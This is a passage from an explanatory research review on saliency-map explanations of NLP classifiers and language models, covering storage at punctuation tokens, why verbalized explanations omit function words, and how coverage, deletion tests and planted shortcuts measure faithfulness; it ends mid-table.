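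McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, found that the full stop's representation contains a detailed record of the sentence in all seven language models they examined. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from this representation. It reconstructed simple sentences, such as "The spy helped the poet", correctly every time, and usually reconstructed over half of the more complex ones word for word. When they edited the representation to replace one noun with another, the decoder produced the edited sentence.

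McCoy and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether the language models use the record, because the decoder was a new system. So they tested one of the models, GPT-OSS, by replacing its representations of the input with approximations built from a formula and checking its answers. The approximations worked best when each token's representation included information about earlier tokens as well as the token itself. Accuracy was then within 2.4 percentage points of the original on all six tasks. Content words in GPT-OSS therefore also carry information about other words, as "movie" did in GPT-2 Small.

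*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) provides the clearest example of information that a model stores but doesn't use. Ma and Rui had language models complete rhyming couplets. In the large models, a simple classifier could read information about the coming rhyme from the representation of the line break after the first line. Ma and Rui then replaced that representation with one from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did, because they kept using the first line's rhyming word. Being able to read information from a token is therefore weak evidence that the token matters to the output.

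### How to read a high score for a storage position

Suppose a language model reads the review "The film was not a masterpiece but it worked." and stores the overall verdict in its representation of the full stop. If a researcher replaces that representation with one from a negative review, the output changes to "negative". An explanation that gives the full stop a high score is therefore accurate, because the output depends on what the model stored there.

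But a reader who sees that the full stop mattered will think that the punctuation influenced the rating, and perhaps that the reviewer should have left it out. The score applies to a place inside the model, not to the character in the text. Deleting the full stop might change nothing, since the model could gather the same information at "worked" or go back to the earlier words.

Some attribution methods are more likely to cause this confusion than others. Leave-one-out measures only the effect of removing the token. Integrated Gradients normally works on the embeddings, before the model has moved information between tokens. If information from "worked" passes through the full stop on its way to the output, the method can trace it back to "worked". It credits the full stop only for what its own embedding contributes, such as marking the end of a sentence.

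Methods that score later layers or attention are more likely to credit the storage position itself, but they can also give high scores to tokens that store nothing relevant. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that models direct a disproportionate share of attention to the first few tokens of a text, regardless of what those tokens mean. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) cites evidence that unusually large internal values at full stops and line breaks may reflect fixed biases of the model.

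Storage therefore doesn't obviously explain the high score of "this" in Feldhus and colleagues' film-review maps, which came from Integrated Gradients. Their classifiers were also built on BERT, which has a special token for gathering information about the whole text and can use later words as well as earlier ones. The storage experiments mostly used models that process text from left to right, in which the full stop is the first position with access to the whole sentence.

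If a full stop scores highly because the model stores information there, an explanation can omit it without misleading anyone, as long as it names the words the information came from. But omitting a "not" that reversed the verdict matters, and omitting a "nobody" that the model used as a shortcut to the label hides a defect in the model.

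## Why do explanations prefer content words, and can they do otherwise?

Explanations probably favour content words for several reasons, some much better supported than others. Researchers' filters remove function words from some explanations, and human annotators favour content words when they mark the reasons for a label. Language models may also omit function words because they explain by association, but the evidence for that is indirect.

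### Explaining by association

An explanation by association links a word to the label through the word's meaning. One of GPT-3.5's verbalizations, for example, connects a review's important words with positive emotions. Feldhus and colleagues counted such associations by hand and found them in 47.5% of the film-review explanations and 90% of the news explanations. Words like "oil" and "supply" are obviously connected to the label "Business", but "the" is not. A verbalizer that justifies each word by its meaning therefore has nothing to write about "the", even when "the" has the highest score.

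In a questionnaire after the study, eight participants who had read these explanations gave an average of 4.50 out of 5 to the statement that associations and context are useful. Summaries of the input got 4.75 and numeric scores 2.38. The group was small, and nobody asked them whether they would mind explanations that left out function words.

The counts don't prove that association causes the omissions, because a sentence can connect "oil" with business and still mention "the". If association is the cause, explanations with associations should leave out more high-scoring function words than explanations of similar length without them. The film reviews would suit this test because about half of their explanations contain associations, but Feldhus and colleagues don't report the comparison.

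GPT-3.5 may also be imitating how people explain things to each other. Feldhus and colleagues cite research reviews by Denis Hilton and Tim Miller, which found that people select a few causes that will make sense to the listener instead of listing every cause, partly to avoid overloading them. A model trained on human writing could well do the same, but this research is about people, so it only makes the idea plausible.

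### What annotators highlight

Human rationales show a similar preference, which the annotation instructions may have caused. We can check the instructions for e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with highlighted words (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018). Crowd workers saw both sentences and the correct label, highlighted the words they considered essential for that label, and then wrote an explanation that reused at least half of the highlighted words. If the second sentence followed from the first, they had to highlight at least one word in the first. For a contradiction they had to highlight at least one word in each sentence, and for a neutral pair they could only highlight words in the second.

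None of these rules is about function words. However, Camburu and colleagues also encouraged the workers to focus on non-obvious elements rather than parts of the first sentence that the second repeats. This probably discourages highlighting function words, since the most common words are the most likely to appear in both sentences. For example, one pair is "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" and "A man is touching a truck". The rule discourages highlighting "a", but also "man" and "truck", so it can't explain the whole preference.

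The workers did highlight some function words. In *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2025), nouns, verbs and adjectives made up 73% of the highlighted words in the test set, and determiners and prepositions about 8% each. The human choices that Kamp and colleagues analysed also included stop words, though fewer than chance would predict.

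The crowd workers explained why a label was correct without seeing a model's prediction. Their highlights are good evidence of what people think should matter, but not of what a classifier used. A system that learns to explain from such data will probably learn the same preference for content words.

### Filters

Researchers filter out some function words before anyone writes an explanation. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2021) uses the e-SNLI explanations to teach a model which words to attend to. It ignores stop words in the written explanations but keeps those that annotators highlighted, so the same word can count when highlighted but not when it appears in a written explanation. Nguyen and colleagues built an automatic substitute for human highlights by comparing the meanings of words across the two sentences, and they masked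 out stop words. Wu and Ong left punctuation out of their published rankings to focus on "linguistically interesting" words.

It can be hard to tell which tokens a study has filtered out. In the main text of *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), Admoni, Amir and colleagues write that they exclude punctuation and formatting markers to reduce noise. In the appendix, they write that the main experiments keep ordinary punctuation and stop words, because these may reflect what the model has learned. The appendix lists only structural tokens, such as markers for the start of a text, as excluded. Anyone who reads only the main text will wrongly think that the scores leave out ordinary punctuation.

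When researchers filter out function words, the filter is enough to explain why those words are absent. But it can't explain what GPT-3.5 left out in the study by Feldhus and colleagues, because their prompt included a score after every word, even "a".

### How readers interpret a heatmap

Even people who see the whole heatmap may not take a high score for "the" at face value. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowd workers 150 short sentences from online reviews, with words shaded in stronger or weaker red. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The scores behind the colours were random, so any consistent preference for certain words had to come from the workers.

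Colour had by far the largest effect on the 7,500 ratings, as it should. But ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suspect that longer words seem more important because they have a larger coloured area. Words with strong positive or negative sentiment got higher ratings than nearly neutral ones. Ratings were lower in longer sentences and rose as the experiment went on.

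Most function words are short and carry little sentiment, so the effects of length and sentiment would both make readers underestimate them. Being a function word didn't seem to matter in itself, since neither a word's frequency nor its grammatical role had a significant effect in this experiment. One participant discounted a full stop more directly, commenting that they couldn't see why it would be important and giving it only a 3 even though it was red.

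Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, and again in English with real scores from Integrated Gradients. Word length had an effect every time, but several other factors, including sentiment, did not. Replacing the colours with bar charts removed the effect of word length, so it is an easy way to help readers notice short words with high scores, such as "but".

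The colours of neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, asked 100 people the same question about 150 sentences from Wikipedia. With random scores, a word's rating moved towards the score of the word on its left if the two formed a common phrase, such as "New York". If they didn't, the rating moved away from the neighbour's score, so a word beside a strongly coloured one seemed less important. With real SHAP scores, the effects within phrases came from the word on the right instead. It is therefore uncertain which neighbour influences the rating, but both experiments suggest that people don't read each word's score separately.

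These studies show that a heatmap can give a function word a high score without readers understanding that the word was important. They are about how people read heatmaps, so they don't explain why a language model leaves a word out of an explanation it writes.

### Belief bias

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than by its logic. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, give this example: all birds are animals, no animals can fly, so no birds can fly. The argument is valid, and it remains valid if we replace "birds" with "cats". But people reject the version about birds more often, because they know that birds fly.

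González and colleagues tested whether this bias affects how people understand a model. They trained a BERT model to answer questions about a passage by a useless rule, picking the first place where the last word of the question occurs. Crowd workers predicted the model's answer to each question, then saw its actual answer before the next one.

| What the workers saw | Predicted the model's answer | Gave the true answer instead |
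|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 16% | 48% |
| Top 10 tokens from Integrated Gradients | 58% | 22% |
| Top 10 tokens from plain gradients | 69% | 6% |

Without an explanation, the workers mostly failed to notice the rule and kept giving answers that made sense to them. Highlights helped a lot, but this doesn't prove that the workers understood the rule. The highlighted tokens may have included the model's answer, in which case the workers only had to find it among ten candidates.

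The experiment also shows why it is risky to test explanations only on good models. Integrated Gradients did better than plain gradients (84% against 79%) for a model that usually answered correctly. Plain gradients did better for the model with the useless rule, where people couldn't rely on their own knowledge.

Feldhus and colleagues attribute a similar pattern in their experiment with film reviews to belief bias. When people saw only extracted words, they guessed the classifier's label 86% of the time overall but 58% of the time when the classifier was wrong. With GPT-3.5's sentences, the figures were 94% and 85%. Some of the drop may occur because reviews that a classifier gets wrong can also be harder for people.

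### Should an explanation leave function words out?

An explanation can reasonably leave out a high-scoring "the" because the score may be noise, in which case mentioning the word gives readers a false reason. Even if the score is accurate, mentioning the word may not be useful. Almost every review contains "the", so learning that it mattered in one review gives a reader little help in predicting the model's output on the next.

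An explanation that omits tokens the model relies on can hide a shortcut, such as the use of clues to the label in SNLI's second sentences. Camburu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the label from those sentences alone, and it got 66 of the first 100 test labels right. A similar model that had to write explanations scored only 6.83 out of 100 for correctness, so the clues rarely led to valid reasons.

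Suppose a capable language model saw both sentences and explained that classifier's 66 correct answers. It could write sensible explanations for most of them by pointing to evidence in the first sentence. These explanations would all be wrong about the classifier, because it never saw the first sentence. Belief bias makes this worse, because a reader who finds a reason convincing is unlikely to look for another.

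The better choice depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who only wants the gist of a verdict on a film loses little if "the" is missing, but someone checking the classifier for defects needs to know about it. A compromise is to say that "the" had a high score for an unknown reason, which adds only a few words. Readers can then ignore the word or investigate it, and they don't get an invented reason.

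### Showing the phrase and the word's role

Quoting the phrase "but it worked" is more helpful than saying only that the model relied on "but", because the phrase shows what the word connects. Feldhus and colleagues found some support for this in their ratings of film-review explanations. Template sentences, which often quote phrases, averaged 4.67 out of 7 for ease of understanding, higher than lists of extracted words. But a different method had selected the extracted words, so phrases may not be the reason for the difference.

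Another option is to score whole phrases from the start. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interactive tool that lets users group words and then calculates a score for each group. "Not a masterpiece" can get a single score, which avoids having to divide the credit between "not" and "masterpiece". Participants in a user study found explanations made with the tool more useful than those from two automatic methods, one of them Partition SHAP.

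But grouping can hide a shortcut. If a classifier has learned an accidental association with "the", a high score for "the film" will look like evidence that it relies on "film". People who choose the groups themselves will choose ones that make sense to them, so how useful they find the explanation isn't a good test of whether it hides a shortcut.

An explanation can also describe what the word does, for example that "but" introduces the point that outweighs the criticism. This is true of the review, but the classifier may not have used the word that way. A researcher could check by replacing "but" with "and". If the probability of "positive" hardly changes, the description is a poor explanation of the model, even though it is correct about the review.

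Language models can probably write such descriptions if the prompt asks for them. The toolkit by Dhaini and colleagues lets users edit the instructions for the model that describes the scores. A user could require the model to mention the five highest-scored tokens, state each one's role in the sentence, and flag any whose role it can't identify. Explicit instructions made narratives about tabular data much more accurate, so this seems worth trying with text.

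### Asking why the model chose one output over another

A function word sometimes seems like a strange reason for a model's output because the question was too broad. Contrastive attribution narrows the question to why the model produced its output rather than a named alternative, called the foil. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied it to models that predict the next word. In their example, GPT-2 continues the text "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking".

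An ordinary saliency map usually gives the highest score to the last word, "from". This is reasonable, because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing" and so rules out most of the vocabulary. But "from" doesn't explain why the verb is "barking". When Yin and Neubig asked why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying", the important word was "dog". When they asked why it predicted "barking" instead of "walking", the important word was "stop".

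The version that erases tokens is the easiest to follow:

$$S^*(x_i) = \big[q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_t \mid x_{\neg i})\big] - \big[q(y_f \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x_{\neg i})\big]$$

Here *q* is the model's output score for a word, *y<sub>t</sub>* is the predicted word, *y<sub>f</sub>* is the foil, and *x*<sub>¬*i*</sub> is the input without token *i*. The first bracket is the ordinary leave-one-out score. The second subtracts the token's effect on the foil's score. Suppose the predicted word is "barking" and the foil is "crying". Erasing "from" lowers both scores by 4, while erasing "dog" lowers "barking" by 3 and "crying" by 0.5. Leave-one-out ranks "from" above "dog", 4 to 3, but the contrastive scores are 0 for "from" and 2.5 for "dog".

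Contrastive attribution doesn't always move the credit to content words. If the foil were "bark", we would expect "from" to get a high score because it requires the "-ing" form. In that case, the function word is a clear answer to the question.

Yin and Neubig tested the method on pairs of sentences in which a grammatical rule decides between two words. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". In other pairs the deciding word is a determiner, as when "those" rules out "guy" in "those lucky guys". Averaged over all the rules, contrastive maps ranked the deciding word higher than ordinary maps did, and the improvement was usually larger when that word was further from the prediction. Ordinary maps sometimes did no better than random scores.

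They also asked ten machine learning graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. GPT-2 was right in exactly half of the cases.

| Explanation | Correct guesses | Correct guesses when GPT-2 was wrong | Explanations rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient × Input | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive Gradient × Input | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
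| Erasure | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

The contrastive versions improved accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points, though the differences were statistically significant. When GPT-2 was wrong, the students still did little better than chance. They found contrastive erasure useful far more often than ordinary erasure, a much larger difference than the one in their accuracy.

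Contrastive attribution adds little for film reviews with two labels. The probability of "positive" already depends only on the difference between the scores for "positive" and "negative", so Gradient × Input ranks the tokens in the same order whether it explains the probability or the difference. Contrastive attribution could help more with news articles, which have four possible labels, by explaining why the classifier chose "Business" over "Science/Technology".

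The question we ask also matters when a model writes longer texts. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that is translating a sentence about a black dog into French and has already written "Le chien est". If we ask what made "noir" the likely next word, most of the credit goes to those three French words, including the function words "le" and "est". If we ask what in the prompt led to "noir", the credit goes to "black". The same attribution method produces both results, and both can be right.

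Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied the idea to mistakes that language models make on standard benchmarks. They looked for the first wrong token in each answer and an alternative that would have led the model back towards a correct answer. They found a clear pair for only 17% to 21% of the failures in instruction following, agent tasks and coding, and for 41% of those in mathematics.

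In one case, the user asked for a travel plan without commas, and a small Qwen3 model wrote a comma where "and" would have been correct. The contrastive map showed that the word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the comma, whereas in a larger Qwen3 model it clearly did. Maps of the input were informative in most of the usable cases outside mathematics, but many mathematical errors remained unexplained even after a more detailed analysis of the model's layers.

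Tan and colleagues decided by inspection whether a map was informative, and often found that the model had given too little weight to "relevant" tokens. Such judgements are open to belief bias because they depend on what the researchers think should be relevant. A second test avoids this problem by masking the highest-scored tokens. Masking about two tokens on average was enough to stop the model from making its mistake.

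## Does high coverage make an explanation faithful?

High coverage doesn't make an explanation faithful, because coverage compares the explanation only with a saliency map. An explanation can mention every top-ranked token and still describe the map wrongly, and the map can misidentify the tokens the model relies on.

### What explainer-faithfulness requires

Explainer-faithfulness concerns only the step from the map to the text. Feldhus and colleagues treat coverage as one aspect of it. They say a verbalization fails if it presents a word that isn't in the input as important, or if it gets the direction of a score wrong.

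Coverage doesn't fall when an explanation gets a token's direction wrong or names a token that isn't in the input. For the invented review "The film was not a masterpiece but it worked.", an explanation could wrongly describe "but" and "worked" as counting against a positive rating. It would still cover 50% of the positive attribution, the same as an explanation that correctly described them as counting toward it. Adding "brilliant", which isn't in the review, wouldn't lower the figure.

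An explanation with low coverage can still describe the map accurately. "The word 'worked' made a positive rating more likely" is true, though it covers only 19% of the positive attribution. Feldhus and colleagues don't aim for full coverage, because a sentence that reported every score would overload the reader.

### Right and wrong maps

To see how errors in the map affect coverage, we need a model for which we know the tokens it relies on. The beer-review classifier of Zhou and colleagues is one example, because it could rely only on articles ("the" for positive, "a" for negative). Suppose such a classifier rates the invented review "The beer was excellent and the price was fair." as positive. An accurate map might give 90% of the attribution to the two occurrences of "the" and 5% to "excellent" and "fair". A wrong map might give 10% to "the" and 80% to "excellent" and "fair".

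| | Explanation names "the" (true of the classifier) | Explanation names "excellent" and "fair" (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate map | 90% coverage | 5% coverage |
| Wrong map | 10% coverage | 80% coverage |

If the map is accurate, an explanation with high coverage reveals the shortcut that one with low coverage would hide. But if the map is wrong, an explanation with high coverage repeats the error, and readers have little reason to doubt that "excellent" led to a positive rating. In that case, the explanation with 10% coverage is the true one, but a verbalizer that saw only the wrong map would need luck to produce it.

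Low coverage is more likely to help when the verbalizer omits a token that the map overrates, such as a full stop or an article. But this doesn't make low coverage a good sign, because an explanation that named "beer" and "price" would have low coverage under both maps and would also be false.

The maps in the verbalization study may be unreliable. They came from a public collection that Feldhus, Schwarzenberg and Möller (2021) present in *Thermostat*, where they also compare its LIME and Integrated Gradients scores for the BERT film-review classifier. Kendall's tau between the two sets of scores was 0.026, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, 0 unrelated ones and −1 opposite ones. The calculation pools the tokens of all reviews, so it isn't a pure measure of agreement within each review. Still, an explanation with high coverage of one map may have low coverage of the other, and coverage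 can't be used to decide which map to trust.

### Can people and models predict the output?

To test simulatability, Feldhus and colleagues showed people a text with one explanation and asked them to guess which label BERT had predicted and rate the explanation's helpfulness from 1 to 7. They also trained T5-large, another language model, to predict BERT's label from the explanation, with or without the original text.

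| | Reviews, template | Reviews, GPT-3.5 | News, template | News, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy | 87.50% | 94.06% | 79.50% | 77.60% |
| People's helpfulness rating | 4.46 | 5.80 | 4.65 | 5.63 |
| T5's accuracy, explanation only | 94.26% | 81.25% | 91.94% | 69.16% |
| T5's accuracy, text and explanation | 94.90% | 81.25% | 94.10% | 70.00% |

People did better with GPT-3.5's explanations on film reviews and slightly worse on news, though the difference on news could be chance. They found GPT-3.5's explanations more helpful on both. T5 did much worse with GPT-3.5's explanations. Feldhus and colleagues see this as confirming their doubts about how faithful those explanations are.

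Unlike T5, the participants always saw the original text and could use it to make up for a poor explanation. But T5 barely improved when it got the text too, so lacking the text can't be why T5 did badly with GPT-3.5.

A more likely reason is that T5 was tested on different texts. Its two GPT-3.5 results match 65 correct answers out of 80 reviews and 83 out of 120 articles, and the human study used sets of those sizes. No whole number of correct answers on those sets would give the template results, so they probably come from a larger set. The smaller sets are unusually hard because Feldhus and colleagues chose them to include many of BERT's mistakes. A simulator that always gave the true label would score 75% on those reviews and 53% on those articles.

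T5's result with the added text also suggests this. T5 reproduced BERT's label 97.62% of the time from the original reviews alone. If that figure came from the same 80 reviews, adding the text to GPT-3.5's explanations should have raised accuracy well above 81.25%, unless the explanations misled T5. A fair comparison would test the templates on the same 200 texts.

The human results have a different problem, which is that GPT-3.5 had access to the label BERT had predicted, so its explanation could reveal the label without conveying anything from the map. Feldhus and colleagues removed the labels themselves and a list of other expressions, but that list has only two entries for film reviews ("positivity" and "negativity") and 28 for news. In one explanation, GPT-3.5 wrote that the reviewer "enjoyed these aspects of the movie", which reveals the label without using a listed word. More leakage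 in the film reviews could be why GPT-3.5 had an advantage only there.

GPT-3.5's explanations also often contained doubt when BERT had misclassified a review. A participant who thought the review was positive and saw that doubt could infer that BERT had predicted "negative". News articles had four possible labels, so doubt ruled out only one of them. The results for BERT's mistakes fit this pattern. On reviews, people guessed BERT's wrong label 84.65% of the time with GPT-3.5's explanations and 63.90% with templates, but on news they did better with templates (69.37%) than with GPT-3.5's explanations (64.53%). The doubt helps people predict BERT's output, but it comes from GPT-3.5's processing of the text, not BERT's.

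The helpfulness ratings are even weaker evidence. When participants had guessed the wrong label for a news article, they still gave GPT-3.5's explanation an average of 4.40 for helpfulness and 5.10 for ease of understanding, compared with 3.34 and 3.89 for the templates.

One way to measure the leak would be to give GPT-3.5 the text and the label with shuffled scores. If people still guessed BERT's label 94% of the time, the map would have contributed nothing to their accuracy. Feldhus and colleagues didn't test this, and they didn't test people without an explanation, so we can't tell how much any of the formats helped beyond reading the text alone.

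### Removing the important words

Researchers can check a map against the model by removing words and running the model again. *ERASER* defines two widely used measures:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Here *m*(*x*)<sub>*j*</sub> is the probability that the model gives its predicted label *j* for the full input *x*, and *r* is the set of words the explanation names as important. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when those words are removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words remain, so a low value is good, despite the name. Suppose a classifier gives the review about the film that "worked" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If removing "but" and "worked" lowers this to 0.55, their comprehensiveness is 0.40. If the probability is 0.90 with only those two words, their sufficiency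 is 0.05.

The test needs no map if the deleted words come straight from an explanation. Deleting "excellent" and "fair" from the beer review should hardly change the output of a classifier that relies on "the". The low comprehensiveness score would then show that the explanation is false, even though it covers 80% of the wrong map.

*ERASER* tests a whole map by averaging the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. The table shows its results for a BERT-based classifier of film reviews. Agreement with human rationales is scored from 0 to 1.

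| Source of the scores | Agreement with human rationales | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention weights agreed best with people, but LIME did best on both tests of the model. LIME has an advantage on these tests because both it and the tests rely on removing words.

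*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) still uses both measures for large language models, but they have known limitations. Like leave-one-out, they can make a word look unimportant when other words carry the same information. They also work only when the model has learned something about the task. On the *ERASER* tasks where the models performed poorly, real importance scores often did little better than random ones.

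Researchers can also check whether a map's scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods designed to have this property pass the check automatically. Integrated Gradients therefore passes even when it assigns high scores to the wrong tokens. Lyu and colleagues found that most authors use only one test of faithfulness, which makes results from different studies hard to reconcile.

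### The objection that deletion creates unnatural text

Both measures have the same weakness as other deletion tests, because the model may be reacting to the strangeness of a fragment like "but worked". A sufficiency score can also be misleadingly good. In the input-reduction example about Tesla, the model was more confident when "did" was the only word left of the question, so "did" has a sufficiency of −0.13.

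In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) think the usual form of this objection is too weak. They argue that if someone replaces certain words and a single trained model's prediction changes, the replacement is unambiguously the cause. A model trained on such fragments might have reacted differently, but it would be a different model.

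They consider their next objection stronger. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on unfamiliar inputs the output also depends on accidents such as the model's random starting weights. They imagine a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. A researcher measures a word's importance by replacing it with the mask token. Every importance score then depends on the model's output for a lone mask token, an input that never appeared in the training data.

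Hase and colleagues propose training the model on fragments as well as full texts. For every normal training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points on six datasets and made the models much more robust to missing words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats a masking test as valid only if the model saw masked text in training. Such training can't make the test valid for a model already in use.

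Hase and colleagues also searched directly for the words with the best sufficiency and comprehensiveness. With equal computing budgets, only a search method they had designed consistently beat random search, while LIME and Integrated Gradients did not. The top tokens of a map are therefore often not the words that best preserve the prediction, and an explanation that covers all the top tokens may still leave those words out.

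### Planting the answer

Another approach avoids deletion by setting in advance which tokens matter. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added artificial tokens to copies of real texts and set each copy's label according to the token. In the simplest version, one token always meant "positive" and another always meant "negative". The copies enlarged each dataset by 20%, so the models still had to learn the normal task.

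Two checks confirmed that the models used the planted tokens. On a test set in which every text contained a shortcut, the BERT models trained with the copies were at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained only on the original data were 50% accurate, so nothing else in those texts indicated the label. A good explainer should therefore rank the planted tokens highest.

Bastings and colleagues took as many top-ranked tokens as the shortcut contains and measured precision, the share of those tokens that were planted. The table shows results for BERT on film reviews. In the two-token shortcut, the label token indicates the label only if a second special token is also present.

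| Explainer | One-token shortcut | Two-token shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies, unknown-word token | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask-token baseline, raw output | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask-token baseline, probability | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients, all-zero baseline | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Integrated Gradients, padding-token baseline, probability | 0.21 | 0.31 |

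Integrated Gradients scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.99 on the same model and texts, depending on the baseline and on whether the method explained the probability or the raw output score behind it. The all-zero baseline, which "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends for text, put the planted token first in only 59% of the reviews. A coverage figure based on Integrated Gradients is therefore hard to interpret without knowing these settings.

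The best explainer in the table corresponds to Vanilla Gradient, which picked the fewest stop words in the e-SNLI comparison. This makes it more likely that some of the function words in Integrated Gradients maps are noise. The evidence is weak because planted tokens are unlike ordinary words and the e-SNLI study used a smaller model. The ranking also doesn't hold for every type of model. Gradient × Input found every one-token shortcut in an older kind of neural network but did poorly on BERT.

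Mass coverage can test an attribution map when the right tokens are known. Zhou and colleagues used the same formula but added up the scores of features they had planted instead of the words in an explanation. A result near 100% then means that the map is right. In their tests on images, the best method, SHAP, gave the planted features an average of only 69% of the attribution, although these features took up 40% of the image.

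Zhou and colleagues recommend trying an explainer on a model with a planted shortcut before using it on the real one. Passing this test doesn't guarantee that the explainer will work on the real model. In one version of their beer-review experiment, only the articles in the first half of each review carried the label. These articles got an average of 15.9% of the attention over eleven training runs, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points, so an attention map that was good in one run could be nearly useless in the next.

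### Tests for models that write text

A model that writes text has no fixed set of labels, so researchers look at how the probabilities of the next word change. Many also replace hard deletion with soft perturbation, which removes tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores. For sufficiency, a token with a score of 0.8 keeps its embedding 80% of the time and otherwise gets a row of zeros. For comprehensiveness, it keeps its embedding 20% of the time. The results are

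$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\; \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

where Soft-NS is the version of sufficiency and Soft-NC the version of comprehensiveness. Each Δ measures how far the next-word probabilities move from those for the full text. Δ<sub>keep</sub> applies when high-scored tokens tend to stay, Δ<sub>remove</sub> when they tend to go, and Δ<sub>0</sub> when every embedding is zero. High values are good for both.

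Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, showed that these measures favour methods that give high scores to many words. On film reviews, random scores got a better Soft-NS than Integrated Gradients (0.132 versus 0.089) simply because they kept more words, an average of 80 versus 18.

Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average probability of keeping a token equals a fixed value π:

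$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here *m* is the number of tokens. For example, the scores 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 average 0.37. With α = ½ they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which average 0.53, and their order stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and compare the methods at the same value of π.

Even after this correction, the explainers they tested generally beat random scores only when more than half of the text remained. Integrated Gradients and random scores had the same average comprehensiveness, 0.499, on one of the two language models in their main comparison. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the explainers ranked the top words badly or the models needed more context to do the task. They acknowledge that a text with zeroed embeddings may still be unlike anything the model normally reads, so the objection to deletion applies here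 too.

Models that write text can also fill gaps in the input with information learned in training. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removes whole sentences from the input and checks how much of the original output the model still produces. If the model learned a person's biography in training, it may write much the same text without the sentence it had relied on, and the test will then underrate that sentence's importance.

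## Why is coverage higher for some inputs than for others?

Coverage can differ greatly between two texts even if the same verbalizer chooses its words equally well for both, because some saliency maps concentrate attribution on fewer tokens than others. A short explanation can cover most of the attribution when it falls mainly on one or two tokens, but not when it is spread evenly across dozens.

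### Measuring how concentrated a map is

To compare maps, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, turn the scores into shares. They divide each absolute score by the sum of all the absolute scores:

$$p_i = \frac{|s_i|}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} |s_j|}$$

The shares of the *n* tokens add up to 1. Adding the shares of the tokens an explanation names gives its mass coverage, and adding the largest shares gives the best coverage possible with a given number of words.

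Bhatt and colleagues define the complexity of a map as the entropy of its shares:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is 0 if one token has all the attribution, and it reaches its maximum, ln *n*, if all *n* tokens have equal shares. It is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy converts it to a more intuitive number of tokens. An entropy of 1.60 nats gives about five, so the attribution is as spread out as if five tokens shared it equally.

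The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income, works in the opposite direction. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, uses it alongside entropy. With the shares sorted from smallest to largest, the index is

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{n} p_{(k)}\,\frac{n - k + \tfrac{1}{2}}{n}$$

It is 0 when all tokens have equal shares and close to 1 when one token in a long text has the entire share. The table compares four maps of ten tokens each, one of which is for the invented review "The film was not a masterpiece but it worked."

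| Shares | Best coverage with two words | Entropy (nats) | Gini index |
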